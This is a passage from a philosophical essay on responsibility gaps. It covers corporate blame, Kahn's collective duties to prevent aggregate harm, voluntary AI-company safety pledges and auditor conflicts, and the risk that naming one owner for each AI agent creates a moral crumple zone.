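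The usual objection, which Thompson shares, is that individuals go unpunished and so have less reason to take care. After the Gulf spill, a national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Managers had approved riskier pipes than their own company's standards required, and supervisors had ignored early warnings that important equipment might fail. A fine reduces the value of a company's shares, but a manager who has since retired may lose nothing.

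This is an objection to blaming the organisation alone. A court can fine a company and also penalise the manager who approved the pipes. Thompson adds that a fine can deter an organisation whether or not it is a moral agent. He is right about fines, which are a form of liability. It is harder to separate culpability from moral agency, because it would be unfair to blame an organisation that could not respond to moral reasons.

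Blaming the organisation does not close an autonomy gap. A company that had built and tested the van as carefully as the engineer did would be as blameless as she is. Pooling its employees' knowledge would not have revealed the danger, because none of them knew anything about it.

### Changing the incentives together

Neither the river households nor the ten million drivers belong to an organisation. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, asks what individuals owe in such cases, where many uncoordinated acts together do more harm than the wrongs in the individual acts can account for. She proposes a long-term collectivisation duty to work with others to create or improve institutions that can prevent the harm. When serious harm is close and an institution would take too long to set up, she argues that people also have a duty to refrain from contributing.

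The number of people who have a duty to hold back affects both how fair the duty is and how reliably it prevents harm. In Kahn's example, 20 people each release chemical A into a lake, 30 release B and 40 release C. The chemicals are harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Under a principle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, only the 20 who release A act wrongly, because they are the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths. Kahn finds it unfair to burden them alone, and points out that the deaths still happen if even one of them releases A. She therefore prefers a principle, based on Nefsky's work, that asks all 90 to hold back while the outcome is still open.

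Suppose, for illustration, that each person with the duty has a 95% chance of obeying it, independently of the others. If only the 20 people with chemical A have the duty, the chance that they all hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If all 90 people have it, the deaths occur only if somebody in each of the three groups disobeys, so the chance of avoiding them is 1 − (1 − 0.95^20)(1 − 0.95^30)(1 − 0.95^40), or about 56%. If a law with penalties raised obedience to 99%, that chance would be about 98%.

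Kahn expects more people to obey a government than to follow informal norms. Some obey because they accept the government's authority, some because they fear punishment, and others because they can count on their neighbours to obey too. A government can also choose one rule where several would work, and divide the costs.

Her first duty helps with the hardest version of the river case, in which the households pour about 450 cans every year and no single can makes a difference. Nefsky's principle does not require a householder to hold back her can when the harm is certain. But she can still campaign for a paint collection service. If she never does anything of the kind, her neighbours can blame her for that, even though they cannot blame her for the death of any particular fish.

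#### A voluntary promise by competing companies

Competing companies can also try to change their incentives by agreement. Suppose six AI companies jointly promise a government that each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, though no law requires either step.

A joint promise of this kind can give people new tasks. Once a company has a safety team, its other employees know where to send a warning, and the team cannot say that checking was somebody else's job. Each company also has some assurance that it will not bear the burden alone.

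A promise to test does not by itself remove the financial incentive to rush. In the race between the two lorry companies, a company that rushes while its competitor tests earns 5 million instead of 3 million, so it gains 2 million by breaking an agreement to test. If an auditor would discover half of all broken promises, keeping the promise would be more profitable only if being caught cost the company more than 4 million, in lost customers or otherwise. A voluntary promise imposes no fines that could add to that cost, and it does not bind competitors who never joined.

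The auditors may also have a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an agency that gave poor ratings risked losing its clients. The agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest securities. Thompson describes a proposal under which an independent board would assign an agency to each new security, and the banks would still pay. The US Senate adopted it, but the final law left it out. AI companies create a similar conflict of interest when they hire their own auditors, and a similar board could reduce it.

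Agreements like this are better suited to a race, in which companies know the danger, than to an autonomy gap. Companies that shared reports of strange failures might discover some dangers earlier, but the van's engineer had already taken all the care that any such agreement could have required.

### One named owner for each AI agent

Companies that use AI agents are often advised to make one person accountable for each agent. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us*, for example, recommends a named owner who is accountable for an agent's behaviour as well as its benefits. This looks like Thompson's remedy, since it gives a specific person a defined job, but it can fail badly if the person holds that job in name only.

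The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it. This is worse than a responsibility gap in one respect, because the search for a culprit ends with the wrong person.

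Some workers are already in a similar position. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used regularly. The doctors among them received suggestions from the software and made the final decision themselves. The bank employees had to explain loan approvals and refusals to customers, although software made those decisions. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes that an AI system has partly or wholly decided.

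According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), one of the bank workers complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". Such a worker is answerable for decisions but can't give customers the reasons they want. The study's sample is small, and each kind of role came from a different industry, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. Some of the systems may have followed fixed rules. The workers' difficulty came from how their employers had divided authority, and could arise even if every decision were predictable.

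SmarterArticles also reports on a panel of experts that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group consulted in September 2026. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, while 17% disagreed. Those who agreed may not favour single owners, since someone can deny that an agent is responsible without believing that one employee should be. The organisers recommended naming an accountable human for every decision, but also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility "remains shared".

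SmarterArticles sees a tension between these two recommendations, and expects companies to find naming someone easier than sharing responsibility. That seems likely, but the recommendations are compatible if the named person has real power. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example names the head of customer letters as the owner of its agent. Other teams chose the model, wrote the instructions and gave the agent permission to cancel policies. If she cannot see or reverse their changes, naming her just adds one more contributor and makes her the easiest to blame. She can answer for how the parts work together if every change needs her approval and she can switch the agent off. It is then fair to blame her if she approves a dangerous combination without checking it.

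Even an owner with full authority over an agent cannot foresee everything it will do. The delivery van had a single owner with that authority, yet nobody was to blame for the pedestrian's broken leg. A company that names an owner for an unpredictable agent therefore also has to decide, in writing and in advance, which failures the owner should answer for without being blamed.
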